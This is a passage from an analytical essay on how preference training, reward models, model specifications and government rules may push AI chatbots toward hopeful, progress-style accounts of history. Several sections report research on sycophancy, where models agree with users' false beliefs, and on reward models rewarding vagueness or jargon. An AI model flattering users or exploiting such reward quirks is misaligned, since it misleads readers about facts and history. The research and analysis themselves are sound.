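The base model was only slightly more positive than the people, so the reviews in its training data can't account for how positive the chat model was. Vicuna's place in the middle is harder to interpret. It was trained on example conversations from ChatGPT, which had already been through preference training, so it may have picked up some of ChatGPT's positivity. All these models are old, and book reviews give a verdict, which answers about history often don't.

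Newer evidence from fiction shows a shift toward calm rather than cheer. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off stories partway through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, from base to fully trained, continue them. A classifier labeled the main emotion in each sentence. These are the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Emotion | Original authors | Base model | Fully trained model |
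|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Sadness and warmth changed comparatively little after training on example answers, so the trained model wasn't simply replacing unhappy sentences with happy ones. In tests, trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models also produced text with less conflict and surprise. If this carried over to history, a model's account of enclosure might leave out the quarrels and the broken threshing machines without claiming that anyone was better off. That account would still be closer to Butterfield's smooth abridgment than to a story of decline.

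Bladon and Bent's test of which country was in the right seems to be the only published comparison of historical framing before and after post-training. The studies of reviews and fiction suggest that a post-trained model might explain events more neutrally than its base version but become more positive when it gives a verdict, such as in a closing paragraph on an event's legacy.

Post-training could also spread a habit that is rare in all of a model's sources. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four recent models write 20,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story". About half the stories had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. The name appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels, and it was rare in web text too.

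Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, which belongs to the same family as one of the four models. Of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, 3,053 contained any of the 11 words most typical of the models' stories, such as "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training favored these stories because they were safe, while many others contained adult content or copyrighted characters, but the researchers haven't tested this.

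A question about enclosure leaves a model less freedom than "Write a story" does, so the effect on answers about history may be weaker. But a stock ending about laying the foundations of the modern country could become common in a chatbot's answers even if it were uncommon in textbooks and on the web. A few thousand examples in the later stages of training might be enough.

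## How preference feedback could favor accounts of improvement

Preference training can make a stock ending common in a chatbot's answers even if raters like it only slightly. The mathematics explains how training can amplify a slight preference, but researchers know much less about whether raters prefer hopeful accounts of history.

### From a choice to a habit

Suppose raters compare two accurate, equally long answers about the enclosure of English common land. One ends with rising harvests and the other with laborers smashing threshing machines in 1830, and sixty percent of the raters choose the hopeful answer.

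Developers usually convert such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each answer has a reward, r, and the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A 60% preference for one implies that its reward is higher by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

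The next stage trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of each answer would be

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. In the enclosure example, training multiplies the odds of the hopeful answer by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the resulting share of hopeful answers for a model that began with equal odds and for one that began by giving the hopeful answer 10% of the time.

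| β | Odds multiplied by | Hopeful share, starting from 50% | Hopeful share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14.3% |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 83.5% | 36.0% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% | 86.5% |

With equal starting odds and a β of 1, the model ends up with the same split as the raters. With a weaker penalty, it favors the hopeful ending much more than they do, because the training rewards high scores and doesn't reward matching the split. Four in ten raters preferred the other ending, but at a β of 0.1 users would almost never see it. Even if only 55% of raters preferred the hopeful ending, 88% of answers would be hopeful at that setting.

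Such low values are typical. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 for one common training method and started at 0.01 for another. But real training usually stops well short of the optimum, developers often rescale the rewards, and real answers differ in many ways besides their endings. So the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts for any chatbot.

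Preference training can also narrow a model's range when raters' preferences have nothing to do with how hopeful an account is. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of a model on the same human-written responses. It reports that giving extra weight to the responses people preferred made the model worse at predicting the full range of human responses, in all four combinations of model and dataset. Giving extra weight to the responses people liked least had the same effect. If raters simply liked vivid prose, a sober but respectable interpretation of enclosure could still become rarer.

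### When training amplifies a trait

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences makes a given trait more common in a model's answers. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks.

Training makes the trait more common if the average of exp(r/β), taken over the answers the starting model might give to a question, is higher among answers with the trait than among answers without it. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the β used here.) When the penalty is very strong, the condition reduces to whether answers with the trait have the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. If the starting model already ends nearly every account of enclosure in the same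 way, its answers vary so little that training can hardly change the share with the trait.

An invented example shows how the average reward can mislead. Raters compare one plain account of a massacre with ten hopeful ones. They choose each of nine hopeful accounts over the plain one 60% of the time, but they choose the tenth, which calls the massacre a blessing in disguise, only 1% of the time. Because of that one account, the average reward of the hopeful accounts is slightly below that of the plain one. Very weak training would therefore make hopeful accounts a little rarer, but training at a β of 1 nearly eliminates the offensive account and makes the other nine more common. If the starting model gave hopeful and plain accounts equally often, the hopeful share would rise to 57% at a β of 1 and to 98% at a β of 0.1. Raters who reject crudely hopeful accounts could therefore still train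 a model to favor more tasteful ones.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reward gap to comparisons between an answer that has the trait and one that lacks it. Comparing two hopeful answers gives the reward model no information about whether raters prefer hope.

The researchers also tested their condition on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward,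 and less often on questions where correct answers did.

Applying this result to hopeful framing is an inference. We can use the algebra to work out what would happen if reward models scored hopeful accounts of history higher, but Shapira and colleagues didn't measure whether they do. Fact-checking may limit a preference for hopeful accounts less than a preference for agreement, because a rater who checks facts will mark down an answer that endorses a user's error but has no such reason to mark down a hopeful ending that is true.

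### Features that reward models overvalue

Reward models pick up preferences that have little to do with quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of chatbot prose: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

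The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. A preference for lists isn't necessarily a fault, since people mostly shared it. But the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, and the disagreement rate across all five features was 39.4%.

Vagueness matters most for historical writing. The vague versions made many broad claims where the originals made a few specific ones, and closing paragraphs on an event's legacy often make broad claims too. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism because they are harder to prove false. However, they tested vagueness with questions about language technology, and nobody has repeated the test with history.

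To trace these preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, and for lists the figure was 65.5%. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model can favor a feature that people slightly dislike in isolation. In ordinary data, jargon may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, and the reward model can learn to reward the jargon instead.

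The researchers then added training pairs in which the losing answer exaggerated the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 percentage points, but rose by four or five points for lists and sycophancy. The overall improvement supports the view that training data caused at least part of the problem.

A small amount of preference data can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues added about 500 pairs of answers, 0.7% of the training set, that differed only in whether they used a list, and always marked the answer with the list as preferred. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Real comparisons of historical accounts would give a much noisier signal, since two accounts rarely differ only in how they end.

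### Preferences that come before the raters

A reward model can also have preferences that did not come from raters. Developers usually build one by training an existing language model further on comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at how each model scored possible answers.

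Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In earlier work, the researchers had studied two reward models from the same developer that were trained on the same comparisons. One model's top answers were versions of "freedom", and the other's were versions of "love". The underlying language models showed the same difference before assistant training.

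Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of reward models themselves, changing only the starting model. In a pair trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the difference stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more from another dataset, the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared. But those built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair from another developer differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That developer's training method may preserve more of the original model.

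Testing a chatbot before and after preference training is not enough to find the source of a slant. A lean toward progress that appears only afterward could come from the raters. It could also come from old textbooks and web pages used to train the language model that the reward model was built from, and the reward model could then pass it to the chatbot. To separate these two sources, researchers would need to build reward models from different language models and train them on the same historical comparisons.

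The values a reward model inherits might also affect whose history it favors. A model that leaned toward achievement might score an account of inventive farmers above one of villagers who shared common land, and a model that leaned toward relationships might do the reverse. This is a guess, since most of the evidence concerns single words.

### Looking for a taste for hope

The most direct evidence on positive language also comes from single words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question. Positive words scored higher, as expected. Differences in strength also affected the scores more among positive words than among negative ones.

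When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the reward models scored negative words higher. On average, they also now made finer distinctions among negative words than among positive ones, although only five of the ten models clearly did so. This is evidence against a general preference for cheerful words. A question about a massacre might similarly lead a reward model to favor an answer that describes the killing. However, Christian and colleagues worry that people are usually asked to choose the better answer, never the worse one, and that this makes reward models more sensitive to what is good in a text than to what is harmful.

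The study also compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website whose users choose which of two Wikipedia subjects they rank higher. Among more than 7,000 subjects, people ranked "Technology" about 48th, while the reward models ranked it about 634th on average. The reward models placed more weight on ideas such as hope, happiness and unconditional love. These results don't suggest that the reward models especially favor technological progress. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models ranked it much higher, perhaps because their scores distinguish poorly among bad things.

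Evidence from complete answers is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that an affirmative tone was somewhat more common in answers that people preferred on a chatbot comparison site (7.3%) than in those they rejected (6.5%). When two answers differed only in this tone, GPT-4 Turbo chose the affirmative one 88.75% of the time, while six open models did so between 21% and 85% of the time. The researchers treat an affirmative tone as a matter of format, like bold text or emojis, so their results probably reflect a preference for phrases like "Certainly!" more than for stories that end well.

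Model judges, which supply much of today's preference feedback, may also respond to emotional tone. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes "sentiment bias" in a catalog of their faults. It tests for this bias by rewriting an answer in a tone such as frustration and checking whether the judge's choice changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies the same catalog to newer judges. A test that varies tone would miss a story of steady improvement told unemotionally.

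Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, came closer to the idea of comfort. They trained ten models to predict people's choices in Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and found that the predictions depended more on safety and "supportive framing" than on isolated keywords. Supportive framing in those conversations generally means support for the user, which wouldn't necessarily extend to historical figures such as landowners in 1790. Without extra information about features such as length and toxicity, the models scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they left much of what the raters wanted unexplained.

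Some experiments build in a preference for positive text. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) describes a test in which a program labeled the more positive of two continuations of a film review as the winner, and the researchers trained a reward model and then a language model on those labels. Such an experiment can show how well a training method works when raters want positive text, but not whether they do.

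Researchers could test directly, and at fairly low cost, whether preference feedback favors accounts of improvement. They could take accounts of the Tulsa massacre that stop in 1921 and add one of two true endings of equal length, either the rebuilding of Greenwood or the failure to punish anyone for the attack. Raters would then choose between the two versions, and reward models would score them. With 100 independent comparisons, a 60% preference for rebuilding would have a margin of about ten percentage points either way, making it barely distinguishable from an even split. With 400, the margin would be about five points. The test should cover many events, because raters might prefer one ending for reasons specific to Tulsa.

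### Why raters might like hopeful history

The psychologist Dan McAdams has spent decades collecting Americans' life stories. In *The Redemptive Self* (2006), he describes a plot in which suffering leads to growth or a better life. It is common in the stories of adults who are strongly committed to helping the next generation, and McAdams also finds it in Puritan conversion stories, the memoirs of people who escaped slavery, and modern accounts of recovery from addiction. In *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them are Preferred in the U.S.* (2020), Kate McLean and colleagues tested people's reactions to stories of personal trauma and found that Americans preferred redemptive stories and the people who told them.

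If American raters also prefer redemptive stories about history, they might choose the account of enclosure that ends with something gained. But they might judge a nation's past differently from a stranger's life story, because they may want a person to recover without feeling the same way about an agricultural system. Many raters also live outside the United States and may not share the preference, since McAdams considers the redemptive plot especially American.

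Some raters may prefer progress narratives because they believe them. Michael Kraus and colleagues reported in *The Misperception of Racial Economic Inequality* (2019) that Americans overestimated Black families' wealth relative to white families' by an average of about 40 percentage points for 1963 and about 80 points for 2016. Respondents thought the gap had nearly closed, when it had barely changed. A rater with this belief might find an accurate account of the wealth gap unfairly gloomy and choose one that describes steady progress.

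Shapira and colleagues describe a similar process in which raters favor answers that match their own beliefs. They suggest that this would make sycophancy worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers. In history, the process could produce a slant even if raters never saw who had asked, as long as many of them shared the same mistaken belief. Telling raters to check facts would help with the wealth gap, whose size has been measured, but less with enclosure, where an honest rater could check every sentence and still prefer the familiar story.

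Raters may also prefer accounts of improvement because they are more comforting, especially after reading dozens of answers in a day. A closing paragraph on recovery can make an answer feel complete, so raters who want completeness would reward hopeful endings unintentionally. Researchers could test the effect of completeness by comparing hopeful endings with equally complete ones that aren't hopeful, such as a sentence on how the event is remembered.

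Instructions to avoid harm could have a similar effect. They are aimed mainly at things like dangerous advice and abuse, but a cautious rater might also apply them to a graphic description of killing. In the 2025 study of single words, some reward models gave very low scores to names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is because such names often appear in the unsafe answers that raters reject. If the penalty carried over to longer texts, an account of persecution that named its victims could lose to one that referred to "difficult times". This sanitization might favor a story of improvement or just a vaguer one.

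### Reasons to expect the opposite

Raters may also reward criticism. Many of them know that chatbot companies want to avoid racist or callous answers, and an account that praised colonial rule without mentioning forced labor would be easy to reject. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) offers weak support for this. Its method breaks a reward model's internal activity into thousands of features and uses GPT-4o to describe what activates them. One feature that rose with human preference concerned ethical considerations, including privacy, respect and responsible communication. These are mostly modern themes, and a preference for ethical language doesn't show how raters would judge an account of conquest.

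Some readers dislike easy optimism. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 overused hopeful plots. They interviewed two of the people who had compared the model's stories, and both disliked straightforward, positive plots and sudden turns for the better that the story hadn't justified. Two interviews can't establish what raters in general want, and both people had been reading many similar stories. They were also complaining partly about craft, so they might have liked a well-supported recovery.

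Raters might also prefer answers that appear balanced. An answer that says historians disagree about enclosure sounds fair and is hard to criticize from either side. But it could be rated lower if its wording expresses doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human comparisons the study examined, people didn't favor expressions of certainty, but they tended to reject expressions of doubt. "Historians disagree about how many families lost land" might avoid this penalty because it states a fact about historians, while "enclosure may perhaps have raised output" might not. Raters could thus reward the appearance of balance and still discourage the doubt that belongs in an honest account.

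Raters who want criticism and raters who want hope can also favor the same answer. Suppose half of the raters want an account of slavery to condemn it and the other half want some sign that things improved. An answer that condemns slavery and ends with abolition satisfies both groups, while one that condemns slavery and ends with the convict leasing that followed emancipation in the American South satisfies only the first. Rewarding criticism would then reduce sanitization but not redemptive accounts, which might even become more common.

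Different companies may also push their models in different directions. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training lowered their scores for Qwen models and raised them for Llama models. As a hypothesis to test, they suggest that Alibaba's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Meta's on helpfulness. Their pilot results also suggest that optimism is not a single trait. All seven models leaned toward opportunities when rating the significance of opportunities and risks, but six leaned toward caution when asked how strongly to recommend acting. A chatbot could therefore describe the railways of 1850 favorably and still advise against building one today.

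### Flattery or a taste for hope

Sycophancy and a general bias toward hopeful history could both produce progress narratives. A sycophantic model tells whichever story the user seems to favor, whereas a model with a general bias toward hope would lean toward improvement even when the user gave no hint. Shapira and colleagues stress that the raters' bias in their theory can reward agreement with opposite views of the same topic, and is not a "global tilt" toward one side of a debate.

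The table gives invented shares of hopeful answers about enclosure, on the assumption that historians' own accounts are evenly divided.

| What the model has learned | Neutral question | "How did enclosure modernize English farming?" | "How did landowners take the commons?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To agree with the user | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| To be hopeful | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 90% | 37% |

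A researcher can detect a preference for hopeful accounts from answers to the neutral question, and sycophancy from the difference between answers to the two loaded questions. A researcher who asked only the question about modernizing could easily mistake one for the other.

A model that had learned only to agree with its users would look unbiased on the neutral question, but its users might still read mostly progress narratives. If most students have learned to think of enclosure as part of an agricultural revolution, most of their questions will assume improvement, and the model will agree. Reducing sycophancy would help these students, but it wouldn't help someone who asked a neutral question of a model that had learned to favor hopeful accounts.

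Even a neutral question can contain clues about the user. A model might treat a question in simple English as coming from a student who expects the textbook version, and give that version. A researcher could test for this by adding a detail about the user that shouldn't affect the answer, such as descent from a family that lost its common rights or a job with a landowners' association. If the account changed with the detail, the model would be adjusting its answer to the user.

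Cho and Koshiyama tried to rule out sycophancy in their forecasting test by changing "a person is considering" to "you are considering" or "your friend is considering". The scores of the two models they tested this way moved by less than two points. But sycophancy is still possible, because the new wording changes who is taking the risk without indicating what the user believes or hopes to hear. A better test would have the user express confidence in the plan in one condition and doubt in another.

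Finding either pattern wouldn't prove that preference feedback caused it, because a model may already have learned the habit from example answers. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, a simple classifier detected the biases in a model's internal activity almost as well after training on example answers (0.755, where 0.5 is chance) as at the end of training (0.759).

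Researchers could get more specific evidence by having a reward model score each pair of endings proposed for Tulsa after three different questions: one neutral, one that assumes recovery and one that assumes lasting harm. If the hopeful ending scored higher every time, training against that reward model would push a chatbot toward hope regardless of what the user believed. If the higher score went to whichever ending matched the question's assumption, training would push the chatbot toward agreeing with the user.

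## What developers and governments ask models to say about history

Developers shape the tone of their models through model specifications as well as raters, and governments have started to demand certain kinds of answers. OpenAI's specification contains a short progress narrative.

In the Model Spec dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant to be "rationally optimistic". The assistant should draw inspiration from humanity's history of innovation, in which "progress and technology have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth", and try to help continue "that momentum".

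The word "consistently" makes OpenAI's sentence historically inaccurate. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, made cotton profitable across much of the American South and helped slavery spread west. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. The abundance went to planters and mill owners, but OpenAI doesn't say who gained. The word "momentum" also suggests that history was already heading somewhere, which is the teleology Armitage complained of in Fukuyama and Pinker.

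OpenAI added the sentence sometime after April 2025. The table compares the guideline in the April 11 and October versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

| | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | "generally hopeful and positive" | "generally hopeful and positive" |
| History | Nothing | Progress and technology have "consistently" created more opportunities |
| Caution | Don't "give false hope or downplay unpleasant information" | Don't "sugar-coat things or overly soften" responses |
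| Only example | Someone who wants to draw better | Someone who wants to draw better |

The addition probably dates from September 12, 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company expanded its guidance on the assistant's default personality. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to the guideline, though both revisions included small unlisted edits.

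The guideline is in a chapter on style and concerns tone. OpenAI adds that optimism doesn't require the assistant to put "a cheerful spin on things", and the guideline doesn't tell the assistant to explain enclosure or the Dust Bowl as progress. But OpenAI justifies the tone with a claim about the past, and a model trained on the text could learn both. In the next guideline, which describes the assistant's role, OpenAI calls the present "this pivotal moment in history".

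### OpenAI's rules for contested subjects

Much more of the Model Spec works against a slant toward progress. When a subject has several perspectives, OpenAI wants the assistant to describe the significant ones fairly, make the strongest case for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". A model with progress-narrative bias would break this rule. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints.

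A few of OpenAI's examples involve history, including a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer calls the events of 1989 "protests and massacre" and mentions that China censors discussion of them. One of the rejected answers describes the square as a symbol of unity and pride and as the place where Mao's government declared the People's Republic, "marking a new chapter in the nation's history". OpenAI rejects this answer for evading the question, but it is also an example of a national progress narrative that omits a massacre.

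Another example is the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI rejects as judgmental the answer that jirgas should "likely be supplanted by modern courts". The approved answer is that some rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds and that many communities still value the councils. Here OpenAI is telling its model not to treat an old institution as a step toward a modern one.

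It is harder to tell whether the other examples encourage progress narratives. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer opens with his regime's responsibility for millions of deaths, then lists achievements, starting with industrialization. The user asked for a one-sided case, so the example doesn't show how a model should answer neutral questions. When a user asks whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day, the approved answer warmly agrees. OpenAI rejects a longer answer that dwells on the nation's unmet ideals, because it pushes critical reflection on someone who wanted reassurance. A model might learn from this to be less critical of American history in general. But the rejected answer also suggests using the day to "honor progress while acknowledging the struggles", which is close to a redemptive account, so a model that learns to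 avoid such answers might also give fewer redemptive accounts.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives optimism and objectivity equal authority, so neither automatically takes priority when they conflict. Users and developers can change either default only with an explicit instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such defaults as anchors for trust that shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A conflict between these two would be easy to miss, though. An account of the Dust Bowl that ends with the Soil Conservation Service is accurate and hopeful, and a reader who hasn't seen other accounts has no reason to find it unbalanced.

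The rule against sycophancy leaves a similar gap. OpenAI doesn't want the "factual aspects" of an answer to an objective question to change with the user's wording. But if two questions about enclosure were loaded in opposite directions, a model could tell opposite stories in response without changing any facts. In the August 2026 revision, OpenAI clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. That may help when a question assumes something untrue, but many historians would partly accept the premise that enclosure modernized farming.

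### Anthropic's constitution

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic is more optimistic about the future than about the past. If the arrival of powerful AI goes safely, Anthropic hopes that AI will help people end ancient diseases and make civilization wiser and more abundant, and it is optimistic about where such a civilization would go. It also describes human ethical traditions as still growing and gaining insight, which is a mild form of belief in moral progress. Its most direct use of political history is a warning that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check.

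Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information and use neutral wording on contested political and social questions, and to present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. This would cover many questions about history, though Claude's constitution has no chapter on history.

The passage most relevant to historians is about honesty. Anthropic wants Claude never to try to create a false impression, even through true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. The answer about the "purchased" Benin Bronzes is a fair example of what Anthropic wants to avoid. But the rule concerns what Claude tries to do. A model that ends its accounts on recovery out of habit isn't trying to mislead anyone, so it could leave thousands of readers with a false impression without breaking any rule of honesty.

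Anthropic also lets Claude choose what to emphasize for compassionate reasons, as long as it doesn't deceive. In Anthropic's example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude might reply, kindly and truthfully, that hindsight brings a clarity that wasn't available at the time. But a student asking about a famine usually isn't grieving, and a model that answered both in the same way would produce redemptive history.

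### American orders on history and AI

The US government has asked for stories of progress much more openly, although not from language models. In an executive order on schools in January 2025, President Donald Trump defined "patriotic education" to include an account of how the United States has "admirably grown closer to its noble principles throughout its history". The word "throughout" is hard to defend, given how far white Southerners rolled back Black citizens' rights after 1870.

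A second order, "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History", followed in March 2025. Trump told the Interior Department to remove content from its monuments and markers that would "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living" and to focus on "the greatness of the achievements and progress of the American people". The order also covers the Smithsonian museums. In January 2026 the National Park Service took down panels in Philadelphia about nine people whom George Washington had enslaved at his house there. The following month, a federal judge ordered the agency to restore the panels.

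Neither order covers AI. A third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", does. In this order of July 2025, Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles:

- *Truth-seeking* models put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideologically neutral* models don't favor "ideological dogmas", and their developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

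Taken literally, these principles would count against a slant toward progress as much as against a slant toward guilt. But the same administration has published its own view of accurate American history. The March order treats accounts that cast the founding in a negative light as a distortion of the truth. A company that sells to agencies might worry that an official would read "historical accuracy" that way, especially since the government can charge a vendor the cost of removing a model that fails to comply. No published evidence shows that any company has changed its answers about American history for this reason.

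The order is also narrower than its title suggests, since it applies only to models that agencies buy. A vendor can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's specification. In December 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

### Chinese rules and "historical nihilism"

Under interim measures in force since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures don't mention historical interpretation, but other Chinese rules do. A law protecting the reputation of heroes and martyrs took effect in 2018, and since 2021 people who insult them have faced up to three years in prison. In April 2021 the Cyberspace Administration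 of China, which also led the drafting of the AI measures, opened a hotline for reporting "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's name for accounts that undermine its version of history.

That version is a progress narrative. In a 2021 resolution on its first hundred years, the Party describes a nation that stood up, became prosperous and is now becoming strong. In a 1981 resolution, it blamed the Cultural Revolution for the heaviest losses since the founding of the People's Republic and credited itself with correcting the mistake. A chatbot could follow the official line and still condemn the Cultural Revolution, provided that it described a recovery under the Party's leadership. Researchers who checked only whether chatbots deny disasters would not detect that such an answer follows the official line.

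A 2024 Chinese technical standard limits how often models can refuse to discuss history, even though refusing would be the safest course for developers. The standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions on topics that include China's history and its heroes and martyrs, and a model should refuse no more than 5% of them. A separate bank contains questions that the model should refuse at least 95% of the time. A national standard with the same title took effect in November 2025. Together with the measures, such tests give developers a reason to train models to give an acceptable account of the past instead of refusing to answer.

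Models from China answer political questions differently from other models. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

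Neither study counted stories of progress or could isolate the effect of the rules. Chinese models also learn from text that censors have filtered. Some favoritism may arise without any law, since most of the models Bladon and Bent compared came to favor their maker's country or region. Regulation might explain why Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted the most, but one model is weak evidence for that.

### From a written rule to a changed answer

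A published rule is evidence of what a developer or government wants. To show that the rule changed a model's answers, someone has to compare answers with and without it. Outsiders rarely know which sentences of a document a developer used in training.

OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and says it wrote the document mainly for people to read. According to OpenAI, models may depart from the spec because training lags behind a revision or accidentally teaches something inconsistent with the document. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. The sentence about innovation may have had no effect on training, or an effect that OpenAI didn't intend.

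In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic outside check of whether models follow their developers' documents. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each, and collected answers from 16 models. Other models then judged whether each answer complied. When a developer's own model did the judging, Anthropic's model complied with its developer's document 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures don't rank the companies very well, because the documents differed in length and difficulty. The Anthropic document tested was its 2023 constitution, not the 2026 one.

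In *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues use the guideline on rational optimism as their main illustration. In the test prompt, a student who keeps failing asks for a comment that guarantees success as long as the student stays hopeful, with no mention of practical steps. GPT-4.1 gave the guarantee, which the judges marked as a violation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more measured encouragement and passed. The verdict on GPT-4.1 is debatable, because the student had asked for the guarantee and OpenAI allows users to override this default. The researchers also tested the April wording, which doesn't mention history, and the example concerns a person's prospects.

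The judges could also be too literal. OpenAI's guideline on imminent harm recommended a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, CPR would prevent the harm. A literal judge might similarly reward an account of a massacre for sounding hopeful, because the guideline asks for hope, or fail it for that hopeful tone under the rule on objectivity.

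OpenAI has since released its own test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to cover 225 points in the Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their training. They give no separate figure for optimism or for history, and one based on fewer than three prompts per point would mean little.

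Adding prompts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the grader reads one answer at a time. If historians would end 50 of 100 accounts of disasters with reform and a model did so in 95, each of the model's answers might still pass as accurate, balanced and suitably hopeful.

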